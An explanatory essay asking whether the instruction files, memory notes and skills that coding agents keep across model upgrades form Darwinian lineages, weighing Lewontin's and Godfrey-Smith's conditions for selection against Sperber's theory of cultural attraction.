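# Whether the memory and instructions that AI agents inherit form Darwinian lineages

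## What an AI agent keeps when its model is replaced

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces text, a surrounding program runs any commands in it, and the results become the model's input for its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run tests this way. Between tasks, they keep project instructions, notes on earlier work, and saved procedures as text. Companies retire most of their models within a year or two, but the text stays on disk for the next model to read.

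Engineers often call the gradual change of this stored text "evolution". Biologists use the word more strictly. Natural selection needs variants, offspring that resemble their parents because they descend from them, and differences that make some variants last or multiply better than others. An agent's notes may not meet those conditions. A rival explanation, from the study of human culture, is that a note persists because each new model rebuilds much the same note from a few hints and its own training. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what the text is, who writes it, and what happens to it when the model changes.

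### Frozen weights and the context window

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and engineers call them frozen because ordinary use doesn't change them. They therefore hold nothing from the model's conversations. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this property statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, and say it leads agents to repeat errors from one task to the next.

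A model works only from its weights and the text in its context window, which is the input it can take in at one time. Current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but their contents do not carry over between sessions. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh window. A correction that a user typed in one session is missing from the next unless someone saved it to a file and a program loads that file into the new window.

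Luo and colleagues write an agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{I}$ for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for what the agent observes, and $m_t$ for what the system has fetched from memory. Everything to the right of the bar is input, and stored text can influence what the agent does only through that input.

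### Three kinds of stored text

An instruction file is a plain text file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, kept in a project's folder beside the code. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as the place for instructions that users write themselves, though a command in Claude Code can generate a first draft. Agents help write some of these files. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found that 17.7% of projects' instructions first appeared in a saved change that carried a coding agent's mark, and many agents leave no mark. Claude Code loads the project's main file in full at the start of every session. The model receives it as context and may not follow it.

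The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census runs to 818 words, and on average about half of its statements are rules. Commands for building and running the software are the commonest content: Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests*, found them in 77.1% of 253 CLAUDE.md files. An invented entry might read:

```
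## Tests
Run the database tests one at a time.
```

Like 74.0% of the directives that Zarzycki examined, this one gives no reason. A model that reads it has to supply the reason itself.

Memory stores hold notes that the agent writes. In Claude Code they form a folder with one short index and a separate file for each memory, and the notes fall into four types: facts about the user, feedback the user has given, the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. Anthropic has the agent skip anything it could work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. The first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, load at the start of each conversation. The agent opens the other files when it needs them. An invented note:

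```
type: feedback
User confirmed: the order tests fail at random because two of
them write to the same database. They pass with one worker.
```

(A worker is one of several processes that run tests side by side.)

A skill is a saved procedure, in prose or code, and a collection of skills makes a skill library. Anthropic advises users to move any procedure of several steps out of CLAUDE.md and into a skill, because a skill takes up room in the window only when the user invokes it or the model judges that it fits the task. People write skills, and agents can draft them too. Again invented:

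```
name: add-database-column
description: Use when a task changes the layout of the database.
1. Write the change and a script that reverses it.
2. Apply both to the test database.
3. Run the database tests with one worker.
```

Of the three kinds, instruction files are the easiest to count, since open-source projects publish them. On October 16, 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, all with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Roughly a year earlier, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) had found instruction files in 5% of 10,000 mature projects. The two studies used different samples and counted different file formats, so the gap is not a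 growth rate, but it is probably too wide for sampling alone to explain.

Projects that work with several agents often keep several instruction files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) collected 3,387 of them from 1,000 projects in a dataset of agent activity. Often, though, only one of a project's files contains the instructions. Zarzycki's census found 2,388 projects with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, and in 1,540 of them the CLAUDE.md only points to the AGENTS.md. Memory stores are much harder to survey, because Claude Code and Codex both keep them on the user's machine.

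### Splitting behaviour into weights and artefacts

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for agents which improve themselves while in use, give a compact notation for all this. They describe the system at step $t$ as a pair:

$$\pi_t = (\pi_{\theta,t},\ \pi_{S,t})$$

The first member is the model with its weights. The second is the "persistent artifact state", which covers memories, tools, code, written workflows and anything else that lasts from one task to the next and can be edited. An update rule, $F$, takes the pair, together with everything the system has observed so far, and returns a new pair. When the weights are frozen, $\pi_\theta$ comes out as it went in and all the change falls on $\pi_S$, so the rule shrinks to

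$$\pi_{S,t+1} = F(\pi_\theta,\ \pi_{S,t},\ O_t)$$

where $O_t$ stands for the observations up to step $t$.

Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that computes response times from a company's server logs. An update to the logging software renames a field, and the agent starts to fail. The company could retrain the weights, but this is expensive and may damage unrelated abilities. It could append a record of the failure to memory, but the model would then have to work out the fix again each time it meets the new format. Lin and colleagues prefer to have a separate "evolver" agent diagnose the fault and propose a specific edit to $\pi_S$, which can add, patch, refactor or prune an artefact. A gate then runs tests or asks a person, and returns 1 to apply the edit or 0 to leave the system unchanged.

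Lin and colleagues define evolution as continual learning during deployment. Their equations follow one system through successive states and include no population of competing variants, so their use of the word does not establish whether the process is Darwinian. The notation also separates the weights from the artefacts, but an agent's behaviour depends on both. A line in CLAUDE.md has no effect until a model reads it, and the effect varies with the model.

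### One turn of the memory cycle

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug in the code that handles orders. The agent edits the code and runs the full test suite. Two tests fail, then pass, then fail again. After several attempts, the agent runs the tests with a single worker, they pass every time, and it finishes the task. So far, the discovery that the tests pass reliably with a single worker exists only in the context window and the session transcript.

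The transcript is the record. According to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation, Codex processes transcripts in the background if the user has enabled the feature, which is off by default. It waits until a conversation has been idle for some time and skips short ones. One model extracts what seems useful from each conversation, and then a model consolidates many of these records into fewer, more general notes. The failed runs might be reduced to a single sentence: "Database tests share state; run them serially." OpenAI provides separate settings for the extraction and consolidation models, so the model that writes a note may differ from the one that did the work and the one that later reads the note.

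Consolidation can go beyond tidying a memory store to writing a new one. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a version the company offers, in which a model reads an existing store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. Users choose the model and can steer it toward a subject, but Anthropic warns that an instruction to change one specific sentence will generally have no effect, because the process synthesizes the inputs rather than editing them line by line. The old store does not change, so users can keep it and discard the new one.

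Codex prunes memories based on use. When the agent relies on a memory, it cites the file and lines, and each citation raises a counter. According to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), a guide to Codex's memory system, the next consolidation ranks memories first by number of uses, then by how recent the last use was, then by how recent the source is. Notes that the agent rarely cites gradually drop out. Claude Code instead limits the length of its memory index. If the index grows past the limit, the program returns an error telling the model to rewrite it, because anything beyond the limit will not load next time.

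When the developer opens a new session, Codex inserts the first 5,000 tokens of a summary of the memories into the model's instructions. If the sentence about database tests is included, the agent can run the tests serially on the first attempt and cite the note. The citation raises the note's rank for the next round. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, $\pi_S$ has changed but $\pi_\theta$ has not.

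### One instruction through a model upgrade

The model changes less often than the memory and instructions, but on a timetable that the user does not set. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates. Claude Opus 4.1 retired exactly a year after the date in its name, August 5, 2025. Sonnet 4 lasted 13 months, and Anthropic set the end of Sonnet 4.5 for November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. Smaller models can last longer, as Haiku 3 did at two years. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. OpenAI's pace is similar; a table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, has the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shutting down on December 11, 2026. By Anthropic's schedule, a CLAUDE.md file from the spring of 2025 has outlasted Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

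Suppose a team's agent runs on Sonnet 4.5, and its instruction file contains the invented instruction from earlier, "Run the database tests one at a time". The team switches to Sonnet 5.5, the replacement that Anthropic recommends, by changing only the model name in a settings file. The instruction file stays identical byte for byte. In the notation, $(\pi_\theta, \pi_S)$ has become $(\pi_{\theta'}, \pi_S)$.

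A different model now reads the text and acts on it, so the text's effect may differ. The effect is the difference the text makes to what the model does, and a team could measure it by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the line in its file. Suppose that under Sonnet 4.5 the agent used one worker for the database tests and ran all the others in parallel. Sonnet 5.5 might do the same. It might also apply the line more widely and run every test serially, which would slow the work down. Or it might look for shared databases without being told to, in which case the line would have no effect even though its wording hadn't changed. Anthropic evidently expects such changes, because Claude Code has an audit command that looks for "instructions written for older models" and proposes edits.

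Different models can read the same instruction file even without an upgrade. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly in September 2026, so two developers on one project, one using Codex and the other Claude Code, can give the same file to two different models on the same day.

The new model may also rewrite what it reads. Suppose the audit proposes "Tests under `orders/` share a database; use one worker there", and the team accepts. Almost none of the old wording remains, but the agent now does exactly what it did under Sonnet 4.5. Memory stores are even more open to rewriting, because the agent writes to them without being asked. The text also depends on which model writes it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the company's latest models save more comprehensive and better organised memories than earlier ones did.

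Or suppose that someone deletes the line in a clean-up. The tests begin to fail at random again, and within a week the new model writes a note very close to its predecessor's, which it has never seen. The original instruction was lost at the rewrite if we track its wording, but only at the deletion if we track its effect. The new note descends from neither version, and it resembles the old one because two models with similar training encountered the same faulty tests. So it is unclear whether wording, effect, or neither is what persists, and a tally of what "survived" the change of model will depend on the answer.

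## What Darwinian selection requires and what would count as offspring

A model can write a note that matches an earlier one word for word but doesn't descend from it. The difference between matching and descent matters to evolutionary biologists because, on the standard account, selection changes a population through what parents pass to their offspring. Applying this account to stored text requires identifying parents and offspring, but some of the most common operations on a file don't obviously involve either.

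### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and most later discussions start from them:

1. Variation. "Different individuals in a population have different morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors".
2. Differential fitness. "Different phenotypes have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments". (A phenotype is an organism's set of observable traits.)
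3. Heritable fitness. There is "a correlation between parents and offspring" in how much each contributes to future generations.

A population evolves as long as Lewontin's three conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and named culture as one possible source of the correlation between parents and offspring, so the conditions do not rule out inheritance through text. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster.

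The third principle is stricter than it needs to be, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and pass on their height. The next generation is taller even if height then stops affecting reproduction. Similarly, instruction files would become shorter on average if developers copied short ones into new projects more often than long ones for a single year. Lewontin's 1980 version requires only that the variation be partly heritable, so that relatives resemble each other more than they resemble strangers.

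The biologist John Endler added a qualification in 1986, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, that the relationship between parent and offspring must be "at least partially independent of common environmental effects". In the case of the deleted instruction about database tests, the new note resembles the old one because of the faulty tests, so on Endler's wording the resemblance isn't inheritance, however close it is. Cultural attraction theory, the rival explanation, is largely about resemblance of this kind.

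Counting offspring can also mislead, because it leaves out time. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. The factor $\lambda$ by which each type multiplies per day comes from a standard equation,

$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the chance of reaching age $x$ and $m(x)$ is the number of offspring at that age. For type A this gives $1 = 2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For type B it gives $1 = 2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. After four days one A has become 16 and one B has become 4, although each individual that reproduced had exactly two offspring. A skill that developers pass on quickly could crowd out an equally popular one that they pass on slowly.

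Godfrey-Smith's conditions don't require variation to be random, so deliberate edits by people and models can qualify, even though mutations are blind. He argues that selection can act on variation that already tends toward improvement, though it may then explain less of the result. He also doesn't treat the line between natural and artificial selection as important, so a developer's deliberate choice of one file over another can count as selection.

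### The stricter replicator view

Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and the philosopher David Hull, in a 1980 paper, built their accounts of selection around the replicator, an item copied so faithfully that changes to its structure are copied too. Hull paired replicators with interactors, which interact with their environment as wholes and whose success or failure determines which replicators multiply. In the standard example, genes are replicators and organisms are interactors. For stored text, the natural candidate for the replicator is the wording, which a program copies, and the natural candidate for the interactor is the agent that has loaded the wording and completes or fails its task.

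Files copied by software meet this standard easily. If a template contains a misspelt command, every project that starts from the template gets the misspelling, and if someone corrects the template, later copies carry the correction. People rarely copy culture that accurately. *Darwinism Without Selection* (Baravalle, 2021) reviews the objections to memes, the cultural replicators that Dawkins proposed. Two of them are that learners reformulate what they learn to suit their own expectations and goals, and that researchers can seldom trace a well-defined lineage of cultural items. Neither objection applies to a digital file, at least until a model rewrites it. When an audit rewords the instruction about database tests for a newer model, only the meaning is preserved, so the instruction has not replicated on the replicator view.

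That would matter a great deal if selection needed replicators, but Godfrey-Smith denies that it does. Dawkins and Hull set an absolute, though vague, standard of fidelity, whereas selection requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Unless copying is perfect, the same degree of likeness will be enough in some populations and too little in others. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave reach a similar conclusion from the origin of life. They argue that self-sustaining chemical cycles underwent selection before there were genes, and so before replicators and interactors were distinct. In their view, the distinction is sufficient for Darwinian evolution but not necessary.

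Under the comparative test, rewritten text can again count as offspring, but the test is hard to pass because instruction files are so alike. Most CLAUDE.md files contain build and run commands, so two files can both have them without being related. A shared oddity, such as the same misspelling or unexplained rule, is much better evidence of descent.

### Minimal and paradigm populations

If heredity comes in degrees, being Darwinian may too. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) counts a population as minimally Darwinian if its members vary, the variation affects how much or how fast they reproduce, and offspring inherit it to some extent. Paradigm cases are populations in which selection can build complex adaptations, such as eyes. Godfrey-Smith uses a handful of parameters to map the marginal cases between the two, and three of those parameters matter most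 here.

Fidelity of heredity, which he labels $H$, is close to perfect when software copies a file, and lower when a model writes the text out again. Continuity, $C$, measures whether small changes in a trait make small differences to reproductive success. Where continuity is high, a population can improve by short steps. Continuity varies in text. Replacing "one at a time" with "serially" should make no difference to what an agent does, but removing "database" from "Run the database tests one at a time" extends the instruction to the whole suite, which could add hours in a large project.

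The parameter $S$ measures how far differences in reproductive success depend on individuals' intrinsic features rather than on where they are. Many instruction files score low on $S$. When a developer forks a project on GitHub (makes a separate copy of it), the instruction file is copied along with the code, so a poor CLAUDE.md may have thousands of copies because its project is popular. A skill that users pick because it works would score higher.

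Godfrey-Smith also considers how much variation a population contains and how strongly its members compete. Entries in Claude Code's memory index compete for limited space, so one entry can displace another. Two teams' instruction files barely compete. A population of forked files could therefore meet the minimal conditions, with almost flawless heredity, and still be a poor candidate for adaptation, because differences in how often the files were copied would depend little on their text.

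### Reproduction by outside machinery

Darwinian selection requires offspring that can be counted. Godfrey-Smith analyses the ordinary concept of reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by particular existing individuals of broadly the same kind. He then collects cases that challenge each part of this definition and ends up with a permissive view. If strawberry plants vary in how many runners they send out, and the plants that grow from the runners share this trait, selection can act on them even if a botanist would call the process growth rather than reproduction.

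A text file can't copy itself, and neither can a gene or a virus. In *Individuals* (2018), Godfrey-Smith calls such things scaffolded reproducers because they depend on outside machinery. He contrasts them with simple reproducers such as cells, which contain their own machinery, and with collective reproducers such as animals, whose parts can themselves reproduce. A virus multiplies only by entering a cell, which then copies the virus's genetic material and makes its protein coat. A file may be copied by the operating system's copy command, a version control program such as Git, or a model that writes the text out again.

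A copied file also contains no material from its original. This would disqualify it as offspring under a proposal by the philosopher James Griesemer, who holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith offers retroviruses such as HIV as a counterexample. An infected cell copies the viral RNA into its own DNA, later transcribes it back into RNA, and builds new virus particles from the cell's own materials, so no part of a new particle comes from the old one, except perhaps by accidental recycling. Yet retroviruses clearly evolve. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "formal reproduction" for cases where the parent determines the offspring's structure but supplies none of its material, and copying a file fits that description well.

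Godfrey-Smith's other examples help with cases in which only part of a text spreads. One kind of transposon, a stretch of DNA that can multiply within a genome, is copied to new places while the original stays where it was. A rule spreads in much the same way when a developer pastes it from a shared template into an existing CLAUDE.md. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins of the same type take on its fold. Godfrey-Smith finds this very dubious as reproduction because the prion reshapes proteins that already exist. A program that rewords every team's existing files to match a house style would be closer to the prion.

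### Parents and offspring in five cases

When a team changes one line of its CLAUDE.md and saves it, the same file persists with different contents. This isn't reproduction in Godfrey-Smith's sense, which concerns particular things and not types. A bacterium reproduces when it divides, even if it doesn't mutate, but an animal doesn't reproduce by changing over its lifetime. Git keeps each saved version and calls the preceding one its "parent", so the edit could also be described as one parent with one offspring, but there would still be no multiplication. Godfrey-Smith discusses metamorphosis in similar terms. A caterpillar could have at most one butterfly as its "offspring", and in a population where nothing multiplies, fitness differences can arise only if the population keeps shrinking. The old version of the file has two descendants only if two developers change it in different ways and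 both new versions stay in use.

Copying a file into a new project is the clearest case of reproduction, with the original as the single parent and the copy as its offspring. The original survives and can be copied again, and each copy can change independently and be copied in turn. But if a project's CLAUDE.md only points to its AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md is not a copy. The project has two files but one set of instructions, and an edit to AGENTS.md reaches the readers of either file. This is similar to a grove of quaking aspen, in which hundreds of apparent trees grow from one root system. A bare pointer gives selection even less to act on than an aspen stem does, because the stem can accumulate its own mutations and the pointer has no instructions to vary.

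When a user installs a skill from a public collection, the published version is the parent and the copy on the user's machine is the offspring. The skill has reproduced, again with one parent, but whether a lineage follows is less certain. If the program that installs skills also overwrites local copies whenever the published version changes, changes to a local copy can't last. Even without overwriting, an edited copy has no descendants if its owner never shares it. Such copies are a little like the ordinary cells in an animal's body, which vary, divide and pass on their traits. Godfrey-Smith calls those cells partly "de-Darwinized" because an advantage one of them gains has little long-term effect unless it is in the line that produces eggs and sperm (the germ line). The public collection corresponds to the germ line, and a user's improvement enters it only if someone publishes the improved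 version. The comparison is loose, since installed copies don't make up a body, but it shows why a count of downloads can overstate how much evolution is happening.

A memory snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's notes at one moment. If a successor agent simply opens its predecessor's folder, the same notes persist with a new reader. If the system copies the folder and gives the successor the copy, the original is the parent store and the copy is its offspring, and the two can then diverge. A company that starts twenty agents from the same snapshot has produced twenty offspring. Loading a note also copies its text into the model's context window, but that copy normally disappears with the session and leaves no descendants, so loading a note is probably more like a cell using a gene than replicating it.

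Summaries are the hardest of the five. When a model merges many notes into one, the notes are the parents and the summary is the offspring. The summary is certainly a new item, but it can have any number of parents. The number is normally fixed in genetics, but Baravalle points out that in culture a person may take a trait from several others at once, and only part of it from each. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle discusses an extreme case in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025). The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings form a single self-regulating system, and Doolittle grants that under Lewontin's conditions this system either doesn't reproduce or has "too many parents" for selection.

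A simple calculation shows what many parents do to heredity. Give each note a numerical trait, such as how cautious its advice is, and suppose that the values are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and that a summary takes the mean of $n$ notes. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{summary}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(\text{summary},\ \text{any one note}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When each summary averages 100 notes, the summaries have a hundredth of the notes' original variance, and a summary's correlation with any single parent note is 0.1. Darwin's critics raised the same problem in the 1860s, when many people believed that offspring blend their parents' traits. But a model that consolidates notes doesn't have to average them. It may keep one and drop the other 99, which makes the surviving note in effect the only parent.

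Summaries of session transcripts raise a further problem, because a transcript isn't the same kind of thing as a note. A note that a model extracts from a transcript has a parent among the notes only if an older note shaped the session. This can happen when an agent loads "run them serially", does so, and the extraction model records the practice again. Descent would then run from note to transcript to note. Godfrey-Smith accepts descent that passes through a different form, since this happens in every generation of ferns. The familiar plant releases spores, each spore grows into a small flat plant that looks nothing like its parent, and the small plants' eggs and sperm produce the next fern. But the older note has to be a main cause of the new one. If the faulty tests would have led to the same note anyway, the new note inherits little or nothing from the older one.

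### Selection by persistence alone

Many instruction files are never copied. A team writes one, edits it for years and perhaps deletes it. If some of these files last longer than others because of what they contain, is that natural selection?

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that fitness is fundamentally a lineage's capacity to persist, and that reproduction is one of several ways to do so. Doolittle likewise proposes extending Lewontin's conditions to cover differential persistence. His proposal, as set out in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025), involves a population of potentially immortal things that neither reproduce nor compete. Occasionally one acquires a change that makes it more likely to survive. Things without such changes disappear sooner, so those with them make up a growing share of the population. On this view, the process is Darwinian because selection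 explains why the survivors have the traits they have.

Godfrey-Smith had considered a similar case, which he called "Culling". A population contains types A and B, no one reproduces, and disease kills more of the Bs. This case qualifies under Lewontin's 1970 wording, which treats differences in survival as differences in fitness, but not under his 1980 wording, which counts offspring. Godfrey-Smith concludes that culling is part of natural selection but not enough by itself. He concedes that the boundary is awkward, because in a population of mixed ages there is no single moment when everyone has reproduced and the count is complete. He later called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue" of the Darwinian process.

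The more substantial worry is that, without reproduction and new heritable variation, selection may amount to sorting by stability, in which the initial variation can only decrease (*Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, 2025). Codex's pruning of rarely cited memories works this way between additions. It can leave the most useful existing notes, but it can't produce a better one.

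Files edited in place partly escape this objection, since each edit can add something new, like the changes in Doolittle's immortals. But then most of any improvement comes from the edits rather than from differential survival. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) makes the general point that differential survival can filter out less durable variants but doesn't explain any tendency to acquire durable traits. If instruction files get better over the years, the explanation has to include whatever leads people and models to make good edits.

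A good rule is more likely to be improved in any given week if it has been copied into many files than if it has only lasted a long time in one. Suppose each file containing the rule has a 1% chance per week of receiving a useful edit that builds on it. If only one file has the rule, lasting longer gives it more weeks in which to improve, but the chance in each week stays at 1%. If developers have copied the rule into 50 projects, the chance that at least one receives such an edit in a given week is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, and the improved version can then be copied in turn. This is the best reason to keep reproduction at the centre of the account.

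The two sides would therefore describe the history of a file edited in place differently. On Bouchard's and Doolittle's view, a CLAUDE.md that has outlasted three models could be a product of selection, provided that it belonged to a population of files and lasted because of its contents. On Godfrey-Smith's view, it has survived while other files were eliminated and has changed along the way, which falls short of evolution by natural selection. On either view, the file's survival alone isn't evidence of selection, because a single file can't show differential survival or reproduction, and a team that never looks at its CLAUDE.md will keep a bad one as long as a good one.

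The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes a model of human culture by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson in which a trait's success depends on both how often people learn it and how well they retain it afterward. A home cook, for example, tries many recipes but keeps using only a few. An agent's stored notes are similar, so it is worth measuring separately how often a note is copied and how long it lasts.

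### Whole models as the evolving population

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, instead treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals in Darwinian evolution. Developers reproduce a model when they fine-tune it, distil it into a smaller one or train a successor. Mutations include changes to the architecture, the training data or the feedback that shapes behaviour after the main training. The training run counts as development, like the growth of an embryo.

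Dalla Riva gives conditions under which a set of models would be a Darwinian population. Successors must inherit substantial structure from their parents, whether as weights, architecture, data or training recipe. Inherited changes must make lineages differ in which states of the world they can distinguish. A model's chance of being copied, kept or built upon must also rise with its success in use, judged across the whole range of relevant tasks. In a laboratory population of very small language models, with parents drawn in proportion to fitness, selection reduced average error weakly but persistently over the generations. The experiment imposed heredity and selection by design, so it shows that the theory works when its conditions hold. Dalla Riva considers those conditions more plausible in the laboratory than in the commercial market.

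In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey writes that present language models show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over, but he compares this to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics and calls it non-Darwinian. To evolve as lineages of their own, AI systems would need their own cycles of reproduction with heritable variation.

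The disagreement is partly about whether a change produces a new individual or alters an existing one, which is also what makes an edited file hard to classify. Rainey's account better suits the closed models that most coding agents use. When Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5 and recommends Sonnet 5.5, customers see one model replace another, which looks like metamorphosis. Dalla Riva's account better suits models whose weights are released. When thousands of people fine-tune their own versions of such a model, it has multiplied, and the versions can differ in how often others build on them.

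Even if models form a Darwinian population, files might too. Godfrey-Smith applies the same test to genes, organisms, groups and artefacts, and allows that selection may happen at several levels at once. Rainey describes firms as another candidate. Firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were held in portable AI systems, someone could copy those systems into new settings, where they would recruit new people and produce descendant firms. A folder of instruction files and skills would be an obvious part of such a system.

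Dalla Riva proves that nothing in a frozen model's context can enlarge the set of distinctions the model is able to make. This follows almost immediately from the definition of that set, which already covers every possible context. Text could still matter, because the proof leaves open how much one text can outperform another with the same model. More importantly, text crosses between lineages of models. An AGENTS.md file that directs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can go on to direct their successors. Its history of copying and editing belongs to neither company's line of models, much as a virus that infects two species has its own family tree.

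## Cultural attraction as a rival explanation of what persists

People who retell Cinderella rarely repeat the words they heard, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep appearing. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) use the tale in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* to introduce an idea of the anthropologist Dan Sperber. He holds that listeners rebuild a story from what they remember and what they already know and expect. Because people's minds are similar, they tend to rebuild it in similar ways, so the story stays recognisable even though nobody has copied it accurately. Sperber and his colleagues call this process cultural attraction, and they call the forms on which the retellings converge attractors.

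An agent's notes might persist in the same way, because each new model would tend to write much the same rule as the last. A file's ancestry would then explain little of its content.

### Copying and reconstruction

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, illustrate the difference between imitation and reconstruction with a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound she hears, but she has to reconstruct the meaning from a little evidence and a lot of background knowledge. When an adult says "what a nice dog!" while they are both looking at a terrier, she has to work out that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

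Their other example is closer to files. A lecturer misspells a word on the board, and a student taking notes writes it correctly. Pure copying would have preserved the mistake, as happens when a program copies a template with a misspelt command. A model that rewrites the file will probably correct the spelling, as the student does. The correction improves the file but removes the kind of shared oddity that shows two files are related.

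Selection can build on small advantages only if mutation is rare. Sperber argues against selection because he thinks people alter what they learn far too often for that. People also don't usually aim to copy accurately. A child learning to tie her shoes does best to imitate closely, but an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start.

Culture is nevertheless fairly stable, and Claidière and colleagues see two ways this could happen despite inaccurate learning. First, people may average what they learn from several others, or all prefer to learn from the same few. Either habit cancels errors without favouring particular content. Second, learners may all alter what they receive in the same direction, which does favour particular content. For example, children hear "red" applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and they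 settle on that region whichever shades they saw. Colour vision doesn't single out a region for "crimson", so its meaning varies more from speaker to speaker.

If learners all alter things in the same direction, copying can look more faithful than it is. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, imagines a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. Someone who keeps copying the latest copy ends up with a black sheet. After that, every copy matches its original, so a visitor would think the machine works. Similarly, a model that reproduces "Run the tests before you commit" word for word may seem to copy more faithfully than it does, because it might have written that sentence without having seen it. A test that used only familiar advice would overestimate the model's fidelity.

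The explanation of stability therefore depends on how things are passed on, as Scott-Phillips (2017) points out in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*. If they replicate, we have to explain how the copying is so accurate, but if people reconstruct them, we have to explain why some types are easy to produce again and others aren't.

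### Sperber's test for replication

Sperber set out a test in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), a chapter directed at Dawkins's memes. An item B replicates an item A only if:

1. A causes B, together with background conditions.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B takes the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

Contagious laughter shows why the information condition is needed. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two laughs sound alike. But the second person already knew how to laugh and didn't learn it from the first. Claidière and colleagues describe the first laugh as a trigger rather than a model.

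A program that copies an instruction file satisfies all three conditions. If someone deletes a note before a model writes its replacement, the replacement doesn't qualify, because the deleted note didn't cause it. The equivalent of laughter lies between these cases. Suppose an old note says that the database tests need a single worker. A new model reads it, checks the tests, finds that they share a database and writes a new note that says the same thing. The old note caused the new one by prompting the check, and the two agree, but the content came from the tests. If the old note had wrongly recommended four workers, the new one would still have recommended one.

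Most real cases are probably mixed. A model might take "one worker" from the old note and add an explanation from its own training. *Replicate after reading*, a reply to Sperber, distinguishes extracting information from evoking it and applies the distinction at several levels of resolution. In this example, the model extracts the rule, and the old note evokes the explanation. The reply concludes that cultural replication remains a useful idea if it is defined abstractly, in terms of information.

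Failing Sperber's test for replication doesn't rule out selection, which on Godfrey-Smith's account can occur without full replication. But the test's information condition helps show how much of a resemblance is due to descent.

### What makes something an attractor

Sperber used "attractor" to mean a statistical pattern rather than the force that the word suggests. In a 1996 passage quoted in *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell 2017), he described it as "like a mutation rate or a transformation probability". *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz 2018) compares it to a centre of gravity, which helps physicists describe how a body moves but doesn't cause anything. The attractor for Little Red Riding Hood is the type around which the tellings cluster, not any single telling.

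Critics have complained that this makes the theory circular, because it explains a custom's stability by calling the custom an attractor, and calls it an attractor because it is stable. Scott-Phillips and colleagues answer that people once brought the same charge against "survival of the fittest". Biologists avoid the circularity by making a separate, testable claim about why each trait helped in a particular environment. Attraction theorists likewise need to identify the causes that bias the changes, which they call factors of attraction. For example, calling "use one worker" an attractor for notes about these tests explains something only if we add that the tests share a database.

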